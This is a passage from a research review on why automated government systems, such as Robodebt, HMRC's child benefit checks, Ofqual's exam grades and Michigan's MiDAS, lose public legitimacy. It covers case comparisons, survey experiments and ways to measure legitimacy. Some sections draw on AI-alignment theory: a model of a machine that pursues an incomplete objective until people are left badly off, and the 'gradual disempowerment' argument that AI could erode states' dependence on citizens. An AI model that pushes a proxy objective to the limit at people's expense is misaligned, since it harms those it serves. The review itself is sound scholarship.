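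| Dutch childcare benefits | €25 million a year from extra checks | Unclear | Repayment of whole allowances, fraud labels | Courts upheld full repayment until 2019; use of nationality unlawful | Weak in practice | Inquiries and a resignation, no survey |
| UK child benefit | Savings and hit rate | Partly, £60 million of an expected £128 million | Payments suspended for 14,400 eligible families | Statutory power to share data | Only after payments stopped | Auditors' judgement, no survey |
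| US Social Security phones | Average speed of answer | Yes, counting callbacks as no wait | Long waits, unanswered calls | Not in dispute | Callers could only try again | No fall in national polls |
| Exam grades in England | Grades close to earlier years | Nearly | Lower grades | Ministerial direction | Autumn exams, until the reversal | Regulator's admission, protests |
| Content removal in India | Number and speed of removals | Volume rose steeply | Lost posts, number unknown | Before the courts | Weak, sender often unnamed | Lawsuits and protests, no survey |
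| Amsterdam's fraud model | Fewer investigations, higher hit rate, no bias | No | Needless investigations | Passed internal legal reviews | Staff reviewed every flag | Advisory council's refusal |

Only Ofqual and the Social Security Administration clearly met a target or came close, and polls show no loss of support for the Social Security Administration. Ofqual's exam grading is therefore the only case that fits well the claim that a system can meet its target and lose public legitimacy, though the main evidence of lost confidence is Ofqual's own admission. Most of the other cases support a weaker claim, that officials relied on figures that looked good for a while but left out the people the system harmed.

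### Effort moves to what the employer measures

Economists have a standard model of how a target can damage work that nobody measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom developed it in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) to explain why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they could pay for results. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and writing, which the tests didn't cover.

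In the model, a worker divides her effort between two tasks, and her employer can measure only one of them. The employer chooses how large a bonus to pay for the measured task. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the best rate is:

Bonus = B₁ − k × B₂

- B₁ is the value to the employer of one more hour on the measured task.
- B₂ is the value of one more hour on the unmeasured task.
- k is the number of hours the worker takes away from the unmeasured task for each hour she adds to the measured one.

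Suppose an extra hour spent checking benefit claims is worth £60 to the public and an hour spent answering objections is worth £80. If each extra hour of checking takes half an hour from objections, the best bonus for that hour is 60 − 0.5 × 80, or £20. If it takes a full hour, the result is −£20, and any bonus for checking does harm. But if better records speed up both tasks, so that each extra hour of checking adds a quarter of an hour to objections, the best bonus rises to £80.

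In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best bonus is zero when work is worthless without its unmeasured part and an hour on either part is equally tiring. Their example is a builder whose courtesy and attention to detail matter but can't be written into a contract. Any bonus would lead him to spend every hour on the measured task. On a fixed wage, he is willing to do a reasonable amount of work and divide it as the customer prefers. This assumes that people will do some work without extra pay, which seems right for most officials.

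The Dutch benefits department is the clearest match among the seven cases. Its managers moved staff from objections to checks to reach the savings target. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different workers. The department already had people working on objections, but this did little to protect that work because managers could reassign them.

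Few of the officials in these cases earned bonuses, so the pressure must have come from elsewhere. In Australia, it came from ministers. The royal commission's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times, describes public servants going to great lengths to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings". The model also assumes that effort is scarce, but software can process another million claims with little extra effort. The model therefore explains why agencies neglected objections and telephone calls better than it explains what was wrong with income averaging or the exam model.

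### When the objective leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this second kind of problem. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. They prove that the machine will eventually make the person as badly off as one likes, under these assumptions:

- The person always prefers more of each feature.
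- All the features draw on shared resources, so past some point the machine can increase one only by reducing another.
- Pushing any feature far enough stops being worthwhile, because the gains no longer make up for the losses elsewhere.
- At least one omitted feature can fall very low before it reaches a minimum.
- The objective never changes, and the machine pursues it to the limit.

Suppose, for example, that a fraud programme produces savings and fair treatment, and the public values a point of each equally. The programme starts with 3 points of fair treatment and 2 of savings. Giving up the first point of fair treatment adds 4 points of savings, and each further point given up adds half as much as the one before. The most the programme can save is therefore 10 − 2ᵗ, where t is the level of fair treatment.

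| Fair treatment | Savings | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| −2 | 9.75 | 7.75 |
| −5 | 9.97 | 4.97 |
| −12 | 9.9998 | −2.0 |

The public benefits at first. Total value peaks at about 9.1, when fair treatment is between 1 and 0. But a machine that maximises savings keeps going until fair treatment can't fall any further. By the time fair treatment reaches −5, the public is worse off than at the start, and the next seven points of harm add only 0.03 to savings.

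The early rows suggest that a pilot can mislead because a modest amount of enforcement may benefit the public, but the savings figure keeps rising after the benefit has gone. HMRC's scheme looks like one of the lower rows, because giving families an extra month before suspending their payments would have reduced the savings by only about 3%.

However, several of the assumptions do not hold for public agencies. Most importantly, people can stop the system. Ofqual abandoned its A-level grades after four days, and HMRC paused new enquiries within weeks. Courts and compensation schemes also partly limit how badly an agency can treat people, although they act too late for many.

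Agencies don't always have to choose between savings and fair treatment, because they also waste resources. When HMRC dropped its payroll check, it opened enquiries into 5,327 families whom its own records could have cleared. At its average cost of £230 an enquiry, HMRC wasted roughly £1.2 million and treated those families worse. In the model, this would be a point where the programme could improve both.

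The example also relies on the assumption that omitted features never affect the measured one, but they often do. The backlash against HMRC led it to postpone thousands of enquiries, which reduced its savings. A loss of legitimacy can therefore limit the damage by making the system miss its own target. Finally, the public may not agree on what counts as improving a feature, since some people want more posts removed and others want fewer.

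*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a theoretical example in which, if there is even a small reward for an intermediate step towards a goal, the best-scoring strategy is to stay at that step forever. Robodebt's letters and recorded debts were intermediate steps of this kind, since they mattered only if they led to recovering money that recipients really owed.

### How a good figure can hide harm

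The models do not explain how a system can harm people without affecting the figure. One way is for an agency to shift work from its staff to the public, whose time its accounts leave out. Some of that work came back to HMRC as calls from claimants. The National Audit Office counted more than 22,500 during the first rollout, almost one for every enquiry.

The transfer does the most damage when the agency also reverses the burden of proof, because the agency can then count a failure to reply as a success. According to figures from Marks, about 91% of the roughly 9,500 enquiries that HMRC closed in January and February 2026 ended in a finding of ineligibility. Many of those people had probably emigrated, but HMRC would also count an eligible mother who never opened her letter as a success.

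Software also repeats a mistake for everyone in the same position. A case in Michigan closely resembles Robodebt and began earlier, in October 2013. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes how the state's unemployment agency replaced its fraud checks with an automated system called MiDAS, which officials expected to eliminate 400 jobs. MiDAS spread a worker's earnings evenly over three months, so if she had truthfully reported a week without income in that period, the system treated her report as fraud. The state could then take her wages and tax refunds, and the penalty was four times the amount in question.

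In its first year, MiDAS brought in $69 million in fines, compared with $3 million the year before, a 23-fold improvement if judged by revenue alone. The agency later reviewed the cases and reversed 64% of the fraud findings, and some estimates that Calo and Citron cite put the error rate above 90%.

One clerk might not repeat another's mistake, but an automated rule repeats it in every similar case. The people affected therefore have something in common, such as irregular work or a flight home through Dublin, and may reasonably conclude that the state is targeting them. The same consistency makes errors easier to correct. HMRC, for example, could restore thousands of payments at once when it brought back its payroll check.

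People also lose the chance to get a reason for a decision or to persuade someone to make an exception. In 2016, Arkansas replaced nurses' assessments of how much home care disabled people needed with an algorithm. Calo and Citron report that it reduced care for a man whose foot had been amputated because he had no "foot problems". A nurse would presumably have caught the error. The example comes from the claimants' lawyer, who had an interest in choosing the worst cases, but officials admitted in court that they didn't know how the system worked.

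This rigidity sometimes comes from people rather than software. Dutch politicians refused to include a hardship clause years before the benefits department had a risk model, and officials then applied the rule without mercy.

All of this delays correction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who keeps revising the machine's objective can keep benefiting, provided the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to react. HMRC broke that condition when it increased new enquiries from a few hundred a week to more than 5,000 within about three months. With Robodebt, by contrast, the warnings arrived in time. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking and insurance regulator, notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, almost three years before it stopped.

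### Expertise as a reason to obey

Calo and Citron argue that cases like those in Michigan and Arkansas undermine the justification for agencies' power. The US Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, and the usual defence of letting agencies exercise some of it is that they have expertise and can adapt quickly to a complicated world. An agency that buys a system its officials can't explain or adjust gives up those qualities, so Congress could just as well hire the software company itself.

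This argument is about normative legitimacy, so it could be right even if the public were content. It applies less well to the seven cases than to Arkansas. Ofqual compared eleven models and published a detailed account of its choice. Amsterdam picked a type of model that let staff break down its scores. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, which officials had tested and found unreliable. In these cases, the agency understood its system well enough, but expertise didn't make the result acceptable.

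Calo and Citron want agencies to keep using technology but to choose tools that strengthen expertise and flexibility. They accept that officials could in principle become experts in the systems they run, but doubt this will happen. The law professor Cary Coglianese is more optimistic. He argues that algorithms could be more accurate than officials and carry out the wishes of democratic institutions more faithfully, though an automated state might show less empathy. Carrying out the law more faithfully would not have helped Dutch parents, because the law and the courts' reading of it were a large part of the problem.

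### Whether the state still needs people's cooperation

Officials have a practical reason to care about legitimacy, because an agency's work normally gets harder when people stop complying voluntarily. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could weaken this reason. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army, and even autocrats need enough people willing to carry out their orders. The paper argues that this dependence keeps states responsive at least as much as elections do, and that it would shrink if AI systems did most of the work and produced most of the taxable income.

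Kulveit and colleagues mainly compare heavily automated states to rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue. These governments don't need to tax their citizens much, and citizens take less part in politics. Kulveit and colleagues expect a heavily automated state to look efficient for a time, with less crime and better services, while elections continue but matter less.

The seven cases show this dependence on a small scale. Robodebt could raise a debt without a reply from the recipient, and it lasted more than four years. Ofqual's grades lasted only days, and they were useless unless schools, universities and students accepted them. But this is weak evidence, because every student also got results on the same morning, which made the problem obvious. Students and their parents probably also have more political influence than people on benefits.

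The eventual outcomes mostly count against the theory as a description of the present, because courts, journalists, auditors and voters could still force governments to respond. The Dutch cabinet resigned, and Australia is paying hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation. But Kulveit and colleagues are predicting the effects of much more extensive automation, and these cases can't refute that prediction. A fraud programme also leaves the state just as dependent on taxpayers as before, and many of the families it investigates pay tax.

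### Inaccuracy, unlawfulness and harsh rules

Inaccuracy alone might explain much of the anger. It is the simplest explanation for the anger at HMRC's scheme, since most of the families whose payments it suspended were eligible and the critics accepted that HMRC should look for fraud. It is a weaker explanation for the objections to England's exam grades, where the model's GCSE grades agreed with an independent test slightly more often than the teachers' grades that replaced them, and to Amsterdam's model, where the Participation Council objected before anyone had tested it for bias.

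Even a perfectly accurate system can produce results that look unfair. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) analyse systems that rank people by need and serve the neediest first until the money runs out. Their analysis assumes that everyone in the same category has the same chance of getting help, whatever group they belong to.

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people. The high-need category contains 45 people from group A and 5 from group B, and everyone else is low-need. With 150 places, about 82% of group A and 68% of group B get help. With only 50 places, the figures are 45% and 5%. The shortage increases the ratio between the groups' rates from 1.2 to 9, without any error or bias in the ranking. Moon and Guha argue that this can make people feel more unequal, but they don't measure how people feel.

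Illegality made two of the scandals much worse and gave Australian recipients a way to end Robodebt. But no court struck down the exam model before Ofqual withdrew it, and nobody accused the Social Security Administration of breaking the law by reporting a flattering average. Illegality may also look more important than it is, because unlawful methods attract lawsuits and inquiries, which produce the documents that make a case famous.

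In the Netherlands, harsh policy is the strongest alternative to automation as an explanation. A human official applying the "all or nothing" rule would have sent a parent the same bill as the software. But automation affects how many people a harsh rule reaches. Having staff average incomes by hand on Robodebt's scale would have been far more expensive, and might never have won approval as a savings measure. Policy and automation are hard to separate because cheap enforcement can make a harsh policy attractive.

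### Publicity and the choice of cases

Journalists and politicians can also create an impression of lost trust. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* put the number of wrongly suspended families at more than 17,000, while HMRC's later count was about 14,400. After the Robodebt report, the minister Bill Shorten told reporters that the previous government had "betrayed the trust of the nation" (The New Daily, 2023). Shorten belonged to the party that had just replaced that government, so his remark is poor evidence of how the public felt.

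Publicity alone probably doesn't cause an agency to lose legitimacy. The Social Security phone line attracted months of critical coverage, but the agency's approval didn't fall. The coverage also helped the people affected, who might otherwise have assumed they were the only ones with a problem.

How the cases were selected is a more serious problem. *Building and Eroding the Citizen–State Relationship in the Era of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Parviainen, Koski and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 60 automated systems that authorities in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States cancelled or paused. Nobody knows how many systems those authorities kept. Calo and Citron cite a survey that found 64 US federal agencies using, testing or planning to use AI, and one agency can have many systems. They admit that they know of their own cases only because people sued,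 so the failures could be rare extremes or a small part of a larger problem.

This affects conclusions about causes as well as the numbers. Five of the seven cases shifted work or risk to citizens, but perhaps most successful systems do that too. With online tax returns, people do work that clerks once did, and many prefer it. Estonia has automated much of its bureaucracy, and Parviainen and colleagues cite an estimate that this saves 2% of its GDP each year. To show that a feature causes a loss of legitimacy, researchers would have to compare similar systems with and without it, including ones that never made the news.

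*Conditions of benefits and risks when algorithmic technology is implemented* (2026) reviews 157 studies of predictive policing and fraud detection. It finds that social scientists concentrate on the risks and engineers on the benefits. Reading only one group's work would therefore give a lopsided picture. The review identifies conditions that affect these risks and benefits, including whether designers treat the public as a threat and whether the system fits its legal and policy goals.

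### Automation that lightens the burden

Revenue NSW, which collects fines and taxes for the Australian state of New South Wales, automated badly and then automated again. *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services* (Smith, Gillespie and colleagues, 2026) describes both attempts. The agency can issue orders to take unpaid fines directly from a debtor's bank account. After it automated these orders, their number rose from 6,905 in 2010 to 1.6 million in 2018, of which only 2% recovered any money. Complaints surged, and the state ombudsman concluded that removing human judgement was unlawful.

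In 2018, Revenue NSW introduced a model that flags debtors who resemble people the agency already knows to be vulnerable. The system stops automatic collection from anyone flagged, and a caseworker contacts them to discuss alternatives such as drug treatment or counselling. The agency had already protected a minimum bank balance, and in 2019 it added human oversight of the remaining collection orders.

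The model scores people from personal data, including their age, address and prison history, much as a fraud model might, but its mistakes have different consequences. If it wrongly flags someone as vulnerable who can afford to pay, the state waits longer for its money. A vulnerable debtor it misses is still at risk, but has the minimum balance and the human check as protection.

Smith and colleagues report that the new system won wide acceptance, even though Robodebt had recently damaged confidence in government technology. Their evidence comes from documents and interviews with officials, regulators and people who represent debtors' interests, not from a survey of debtors. They also chose the case because people had received it well, so the selection favors success over failure. Because the agency changed its policy, model and staffing within a few years, the case can't show which change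 mattered most.

Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, uses data matching much as HMRC's original pilot used payroll records, to leave eligible people alone. States must periodically check whether members still qualify. Federal rules require them to look first at information they can already get, such as wage records, and to renew coverage without a form if those records show the person is eligible. But a member whose records are incomplete still gets a form, and can lose her insurance by failing to return it.

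## What surveys and experiments show about automated decisions

The seven cases can't show which feature of an automated system makes an agency lose legitimacy, because the systems differed in many ways at once. In a survey experiment, researchers can change one feature at a time. They write short descriptions of a decision, called vignettes, give different versions to people at random and compare the answers. The weakness is that respondents are only reading about a decision and haven't had their own payments stopped.

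### Trust and control in a British experiment

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, treat public-sector AI as a case of delegation. The public hands power to officials, who hand some of it to a machine. They used theories of delegation to predict three public objections: that nobody can see how the system decides, that the state can no longer manage without it, and that citizens can't challenge it.

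The researchers recruited 1,201 people from an online panel, chosen to resemble the UK population in sex, age and political affiliation, and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each person read one vignette about tax returns, one about welfare applications and one about bail. Each vignette came in one of five versions, chosen at random. In one, human officials did the work slowly and inconsistently. In another, AI did it faster and more consistently. The other three repeated the favourable AI text and added a paragraph about one of AI's drawbacks.

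After each vignette, respondents rated their agreement with two statements about trust in government and two about losing control over its decisions, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Version | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, with dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, with little chance to challenge it | 2.76 | 5.36 |
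| AI, with opaque decisions | 2.66 | 5.43 |

The favourable AI version raised trust by half a point but made people feel less in control. Adding any of the drawbacks to it lowered trust by about a point, to below the level for human officials. About 45% of those who read the human version wanted the state to use more AI, while between 66% and 71% of those who read about a drawback wanted it to use less.

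Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success". An agency automates a routine task, the service improves and trust rises, so the agency automates more and lets experienced staff go. Later, people discover that nobody can explain or reverse the decisions, and trust falls. The experiment imitates this sequence by showing the early and late stages to different people on the same day, so it can't show that public opinion would move from one to the other. HMRC's child benefit scheme is only partly similar. Its successful pilot was followed by a scandal, but HMRC had changed the process in between.

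The vignettes also limit what can be concluded from the results. The paragraphs about drawbacks use strong language to describe systems that have already gone wrong. One says that a tax office has become a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". In a pre-test with 301 people, the paragraph about challenging decisions made respondents less confident that they could contest unfair treatment, so they understood it. But real claimants would have to discover the problem for themselves, and many might never do so.

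No version described human officials who worked quickly or whom nobody could challenge. The gain in trust may therefore come from speed, and the loss from bad administration of any kind. One of the two trust statements was about whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", which the favourable AI version had just described it as doing.

The results for welfare are weaker than the averages suggest. In the tax vignettes, dependency lowered trust by 0.55 points compared with human officials, and the lack of a way to challenge decisions lowered it by 0.57. In the welfare vignettes, the falls were only 0.24 and 0.20, and neither was statistically significant. Opacity lowered trust in the welfare system significantly, by 0.40 points. The human welfare office in the vignette took four to six weeks to process a standard application and caused hardship, so respondents may have thought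 a fast system that was hard to challenge was not much worse. Each drawback still lowered their sense of control by more than a point.

### Oversight, appeals and good outcomes

People sometimes prefer decisions made by algorithms to decisions made by humans. In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin asked 294 people to rate government decisions made by computer programs and 305 to rate decisions made by humans. Each person read 30 vignettes about matters ranging from potholes to parole and marked, on a slider from −100 to 100, how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate. The vignettes varied the error rate, the source of the data and, for algorithms only, the safeguards.

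Algorithms overseen by a professional scored 8.9 on average, compared with −8.7 for human decisions. Algorithms scored −3.9 when the agency only announced their use, and −26.4 when there was neither notice nor oversight. The comparison with humans is slightly unfair because the vignettes about human decisions never mentioned oversight.

Respondents also penalized human mistakes more heavily than algorithmic ones. For each additional ten percentage points of error, human decisions lost 14.8 points and algorithmic decisions lost 10.8. When decisions were based on people's general online browsing instead of data collected for the purpose, human decisions lost 22.8 points and algorithmic decisions lost 8.3.

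Adding an overseer to an algorithm that had no safeguards raised respondents' rating of it by 34 points, as much as cutting its error rate by about 32 percentage points. Respondents read in the vignettes only that the organisation had hired a professional, and the stated error rate stayed the same. It is a little alarming that an agency could apparently gain perceived legitimacy from an overseer who corrects nothing. HMRC offered similar reassurance when it said that staff made every decision to suspend child benefit.

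In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) also studied decisions by companies, such as hiring and insurance claims, using nine surveys with about 4,200 responses. They varied whether the person in each vignette got what she wanted and whether she could appeal, to separate the effects of outcome and process. In some vignettes, the program had also relied partly on race.

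| Average legitimacy rating | No appeal mentioned | Appeal available |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 33.2 | 35.8 |
| Bad outcome | −4.1 | 17.9 |
| Good outcome, race used | −34.2 | −24.6 |
| Bad outcome, race used | −43.6 | −33.2 |

An appeal barely changed how people rated a good outcome, but it raised the rating of a bad one by 22 points. This supports Tyler's view that a fair process helps people accept losing. It also shows the limits of that view, because a bad outcome with an appeal still scored well below a good outcome without one. Neither a good outcome nor an appeal came close to making up for the use of race.

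The 22-point gain probably overstates what an appeal adds. It comes from comparing separate surveys, run over four months with different respondents. In the survey that varied outcomes and safeguards together, offering an appeal scored only about 8 points higher than telling people that a program had made the decision.

Other safeguards did worse. In the survey without outcomes, human oversight scored about 6 points lower than simple notice, but in the government study it scored 11 points higher, possibly because the government vignettes stated an error rate and so gave an overseer errors to catch. Whatever the reason, the conflicting results make it hard to recommend human oversight as a general remedy for lost legitimacy.

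Both studies used paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and neither was designed to represent national opinion. Respondents were asked about the legitimacy of single decisions, so they could call a parole decision illegitimate and still believe that the parole board has the right to make such decisions.

### Explanations and their limits

An agency can be open about an algorithm by giving outsiders access to it or by explaining its decisions. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested both approaches in two invented situations: a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, and suspected welfare fraud, where they have more. Explanations made the decisions seem more trustworthy, but access alone was not enough.

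FORRT's database of replications lists one attempt to repeat the study *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. Fang and colleagues' 2025 replication, in a different culture, had a mixed result. Explanations again raised trust, but access to the algorithm mattered too. The finding that explanations raise trust is therefore the safer one, and how much publishing an algorithm helps may depend on the country.

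Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, ran two experiments on software that police use to give recommendations to the public. The second, with 1,005 people, tested explanations that included specific instructions on how to get the desired result. They concluded that explanations of any form strengthened trust, including trusting behaviour. They suggest that people may be responding to the government's effort, whatever the explanation contains.

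If that is right, trust is a poor measure of an explanation's quality. A clear letter about income averaging might have made Robodebt look more trustworthy while still demanding money that the recipient didn't owe. An explanation that helped her spot the error might have justifiably lowered her trust in the agency.

Explanations also can't settle disagreements about what is fair. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on hiring and bail with 1,193 people in total. Some participants read that an algorithm treated all groups equally, some that it favoured historically privileged groups, and some that it favoured historically marginalised groups. The rest learned nothing about how the algorithm treated different groups.

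People of all political leanings approved of algorithms that treated groups equally and condemned those that favoured the privileged. They disagreed about algorithms that favoured the marginalised. In hiring, liberals rated these as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives rated them as badly as discrimination. In bail decisions, the disagreement was between racial minorities and the majority. Reading beforehand that hiring or bail decisions were systematically unjust didn't change participants' views of such algorithms. A city that corrects a fraud model in favour of a disadvantaged group could therefore gain legitimacy with some residents and lose it with others, even if everyone understood what it had done.

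### How visa applicants interpret a process they can't see

People who deal with a real system rarely get the tidy description that a vignette provides. Canada's immigration department uses software to sort applications for temporary resident visas, which visitors from many countries need. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared the official account of this system with what applicants wrote online. According to the department's documents, it works as follows:

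1. A decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of simple tests, puts applications into tiers by complexity.
2. For some applications, the system itself decides that the applicant is eligible.
3. An officer then checks whether that person is admissible to Canada, and can reopen the question of eligibility.
4. Officers decide all the other applications. Only an officer can refuse one, and officers don't see the sorting rules or the system's analysis.

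On paper, the system's design is cautious. The department published an assessment that rated the system's overall impact as moderate and its effect on people's rights and freedoms as little or none. Canada's National Research Council reviewed the model and praised its transparency.

Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five immigration forums on Reddit in September 2025. They grouped the posts by topic with software, then read the relevant groups closely. Only about 160 of the posts (5%) were specifically about this type of visa.

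Users tried to work out the visa rules by comparing one another's results. One described a friend who needed a visa for a four-hour stopover in Canada on the way to Japan. The friend had declared C$1,500 for the stay and was refused on the grounds that his finances were insufficient. "Is this not enough?" the user asked. Other users advised applicants to prove that they owned property or to include a letter from an employer. Some wondered whether holding an American visa would speed things up.

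Waiting was the other main theme. Users reported that the official estimate of the wait had risen from around 210 days to more than 390, and they compared their own dates to make better forecasts. One pregnant woman wanted her parents to visit before her due date in November, but worried that another refusal would hurt their future chances. In its assessment, the department gave little weight to delays of a few months, which would matter a great deal to her.

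Das and colleagues argue that the department's transparency serves auditors, who can inspect the decision tree, more than applicants, who see a stock refusal and a waiting time. They add that experiences differ by country, and that automation mostly speeds up applications that were already simple. Officials may also face more work if applicants guess at the rules and tailor or misrepresent their circumstances to fit them.

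The posts are good evidence of what confuses some applicants, but not of what the software did. An officer made every refusal, and users rarely mentioned the algorithm. Long waits could have resulted from staffing, policy or the number of applications. People who are approved quickly have less reason to post, and the researchers say they don't treat the posts as representative of public opinion.

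The posts also contain little evidence of lost legitimacy. Most users who discussed refusals asked how to satisfy the officer next time and didn't dispute Canada's right to refuse visas. They may have accepted the system, or arguing may just have seemed useless to people who still wanted a visa.

### What people learn about government from welfare programmes

A longer tradition of research, known as policy feedback, studies how public programmes shape the political attitudes and behaviour of the people who use them. In *Lessons of Welfare* (1999), the political scientist Joe Soss compared recipients of two US benefits. One was Aid to Families with Dependent Children, a means-tested payment to poor families that Congress abolished in 1996. The other was Social Security Disability Insurance, which disabled workers earn through their contributions.

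Recipients of the family payment dealt with caseworkers who could call them in, demand documents and cut their benefits. In long interviews, many told Soss that complaining was pointless or risky, and they had come to expect the same of government in general. Disability recipients had less intrusive contact with their agency and more often thought officials would respond to them. In national survey data, recipients of the family payment were also less likely to vote than otherwise similar people, but disability recipients were not.

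The two groups differed before they claimed benefits, most obviously in their work histories, so the programmes may not explain the whole gap. Within the poorer group, Soss found that parents who had also taken part in Head Start, a preschool programme that gives parents a say in how it is run, felt more able to influence government than the others did. But these parents may already have been more confident when they joined.

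Oregon's 2008 Medicaid lottery provides cleaner evidence. The state had too few places in the programme, so it drew names for the chance to apply. Katherine Baicker and Amy Finkelstein (2019), in *The Impact of Medicaid Expansion on Voter Participation*, found that gaining coverage raised turnout in that November's presidential election by about 7%, with no increase in later elections. Because names were drawn at random, differences in character or background can't explain the result. However, the lottery tested the effect of receiving a benefit, not of fair or unfair treatment, and turnout doesn't directly measure trust, since people can also vote out of anger.

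Neither study concerned automation, and Soss's findings could support arguments for or against it. An automated system that repeatedly asks families to prove their innocence resembles the family payment, while one that confirms their entitlement from payroll records and leaves them alone is closer to disability insurance. The number and tone of the demands may matter more than whether a person or a program sends them.

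### Whether fairer treatment changes behaviour

Tyler's theory predicts that people who feel fairly treated will see the authority as legitimate and obey it voluntarily. In *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017), the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep accepted that people who think the police are fair also report obeying the law more. But they argued that researchers had not shown that changing how police treat people makes those people more law-abiding.

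They object that something else could produce both the opinion and the behaviour. A person who grew up in a safe neighbourhood with law-abiding parents may think well of the police and also have little inclination to steal. If so, politer officers would change neither. Breaking the law may also lead to worse encounters with police, which would reverse the supposed direction of cause and effect.

Tyler replied the same year, in *Procedural Justice and Policing: A Rush to Judgment?*, that the critics expected too much of a young body of policing research and gave too little weight to the wider literature. Experiments in other settings, including workplaces, had found that fair procedures had effects. This is a reasonable defence of the general psychological theory, but it is less convincing for a benefits agency, because an employee has a continuing relationship with her manager, while a claimant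 may receive only a letter.

Field trials with the police have had mixed results. In Queensland, Australia, Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 60 roadside breath-testing operations to normal practice or to a script that explained the stop, invited drivers' views and thanked them. Drivers who heard the script viewed the police more favourably, although only about 13% of drivers returned the questionnaire. Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford (2015) ran a similar trial in Scotland, where drivers in the group meant to get fairer treatment were less satisfied and less trusting. MacQueen and Bradford later blamed much of this on how the police force had introduced the trial to its officers.

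The strongest test of behaviour was a study by David Weisburd and colleagues (2022) of 28 officers and 120 high-crime street locations in three US cities. Half the officers received intensive training in procedural justice. Recorded crime fell by 14% at their locations relative to the other officers' locations, and residents there were less likely to say that police harassed people or used unnecessary force. But residents' ratings of police fairness and legitimacy did not differ significantly between the two groups.

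That result partly answers Nagin and Telep's criticism, since training in fair treatment can apparently reduce crime. But the trial gives little reason to think the training worked by making the police more legitimate, which strengthens the rest of their criticism. The trained officers also made far fewer arrests, and they may simply have handled situations better. Matias's experiment on Reddit doesn't establish that legitimacy caused compliance either, since the newcomers who complied may simply not have known the rules before.

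For automated decisions, the first link in Tyler's chain, from process to perception, is the best supported. In several experiments, people judged a decision more favourably when it came with an explanation or a right of appeal. But the size of the effect is uncertain, and the Scottish trial showed that a real organisation can carry out a sensible idea badly. There is much less evidence that people's judgement of one decision affects their judgement of the authority behind it. Wuttke and colleagues found that descriptions of AI changed trust in government as a whole, but they measured that trust only minutes after people had read the descriptions.

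The link from perceived legitimacy to behaviour has the weakest evidence, partly because researchers can randomly assign the letter or script people receive but not what they believe. Soss's interviews make it plausible that people apply what they learn from one office to the rest of the state, but they are far from proving that a parent whose benefits were wrongly suspended will later ignore a tax demand. An agency that justifies a fairer process by predicting higher compliance is therefore relying on the least certain part of the theory. It has better evidence that people will consider the process fairer.

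## How legitimacy can be measured

Part of the vision in the 2018 to 2024 fraud and error strategy of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most benefits, was that Parliament and the public should recognise the department as administering benefits fairly. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), DWP later acknowledged that the objectives listed alongside this vision were principles rather than deliverables. An agency could hold itself to such a vision by measuring what people say about the agency, what they do, and features of its own process, such as how long it takes to correct an error.

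### What people say

Researchers usually measure perceived legitimacy by asking several survey questions and averaging the answers. The 2010 European Social Survey measured procedural justice by asking people in more than 20 countries how often the police treat people with respect, make fair decisions and explain them. It measured legitimacy by asking how strongly people felt a duty to obey the police, even if they disagreed. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, regularly asks people to rate their trust in national government from 0 to 10.

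A benefits agency could adapt these questions by asking how far claimants agree with statements such as:

- "The department gave me a fair chance to explain my circumstances before it acted." (procedural justice)
- "The department has the right to decide whether I am entitled to this benefit." (legitimacy)
- "The department uses that right properly." (legitimacy)

The first statement is about voice. *Reforming Benefits Decision Making* (2024), by the British legal organisations JUSTICE and AJC, similarly recommends giving proper weight to claimants' own accounts.

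The criminologist Justice Tankebe argues that people may report a duty to obey because they feel powerless, not because they think the authority is justified. Asking whether the agency has the right to decide partly avoids this problem, but a claimant who depends on the agency may still give the answer that feels safe, so an independent body should run the survey.

Questionnaires about algorithms are newer. Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, asked university students in Bangladesh about five everyday uses, including ride-sharing and beauty filters. None of these can stop someone's income, so a benefits agency would need to adapt the questions before using them. The paper also describes an experiment in which people's ratings of fairness depended more on whether the outcome was favourable than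 on how the system explained it. A survey should therefore compare people who had the same outcome. Otherwise, an agency could raise its fairness score just by approving more claims.

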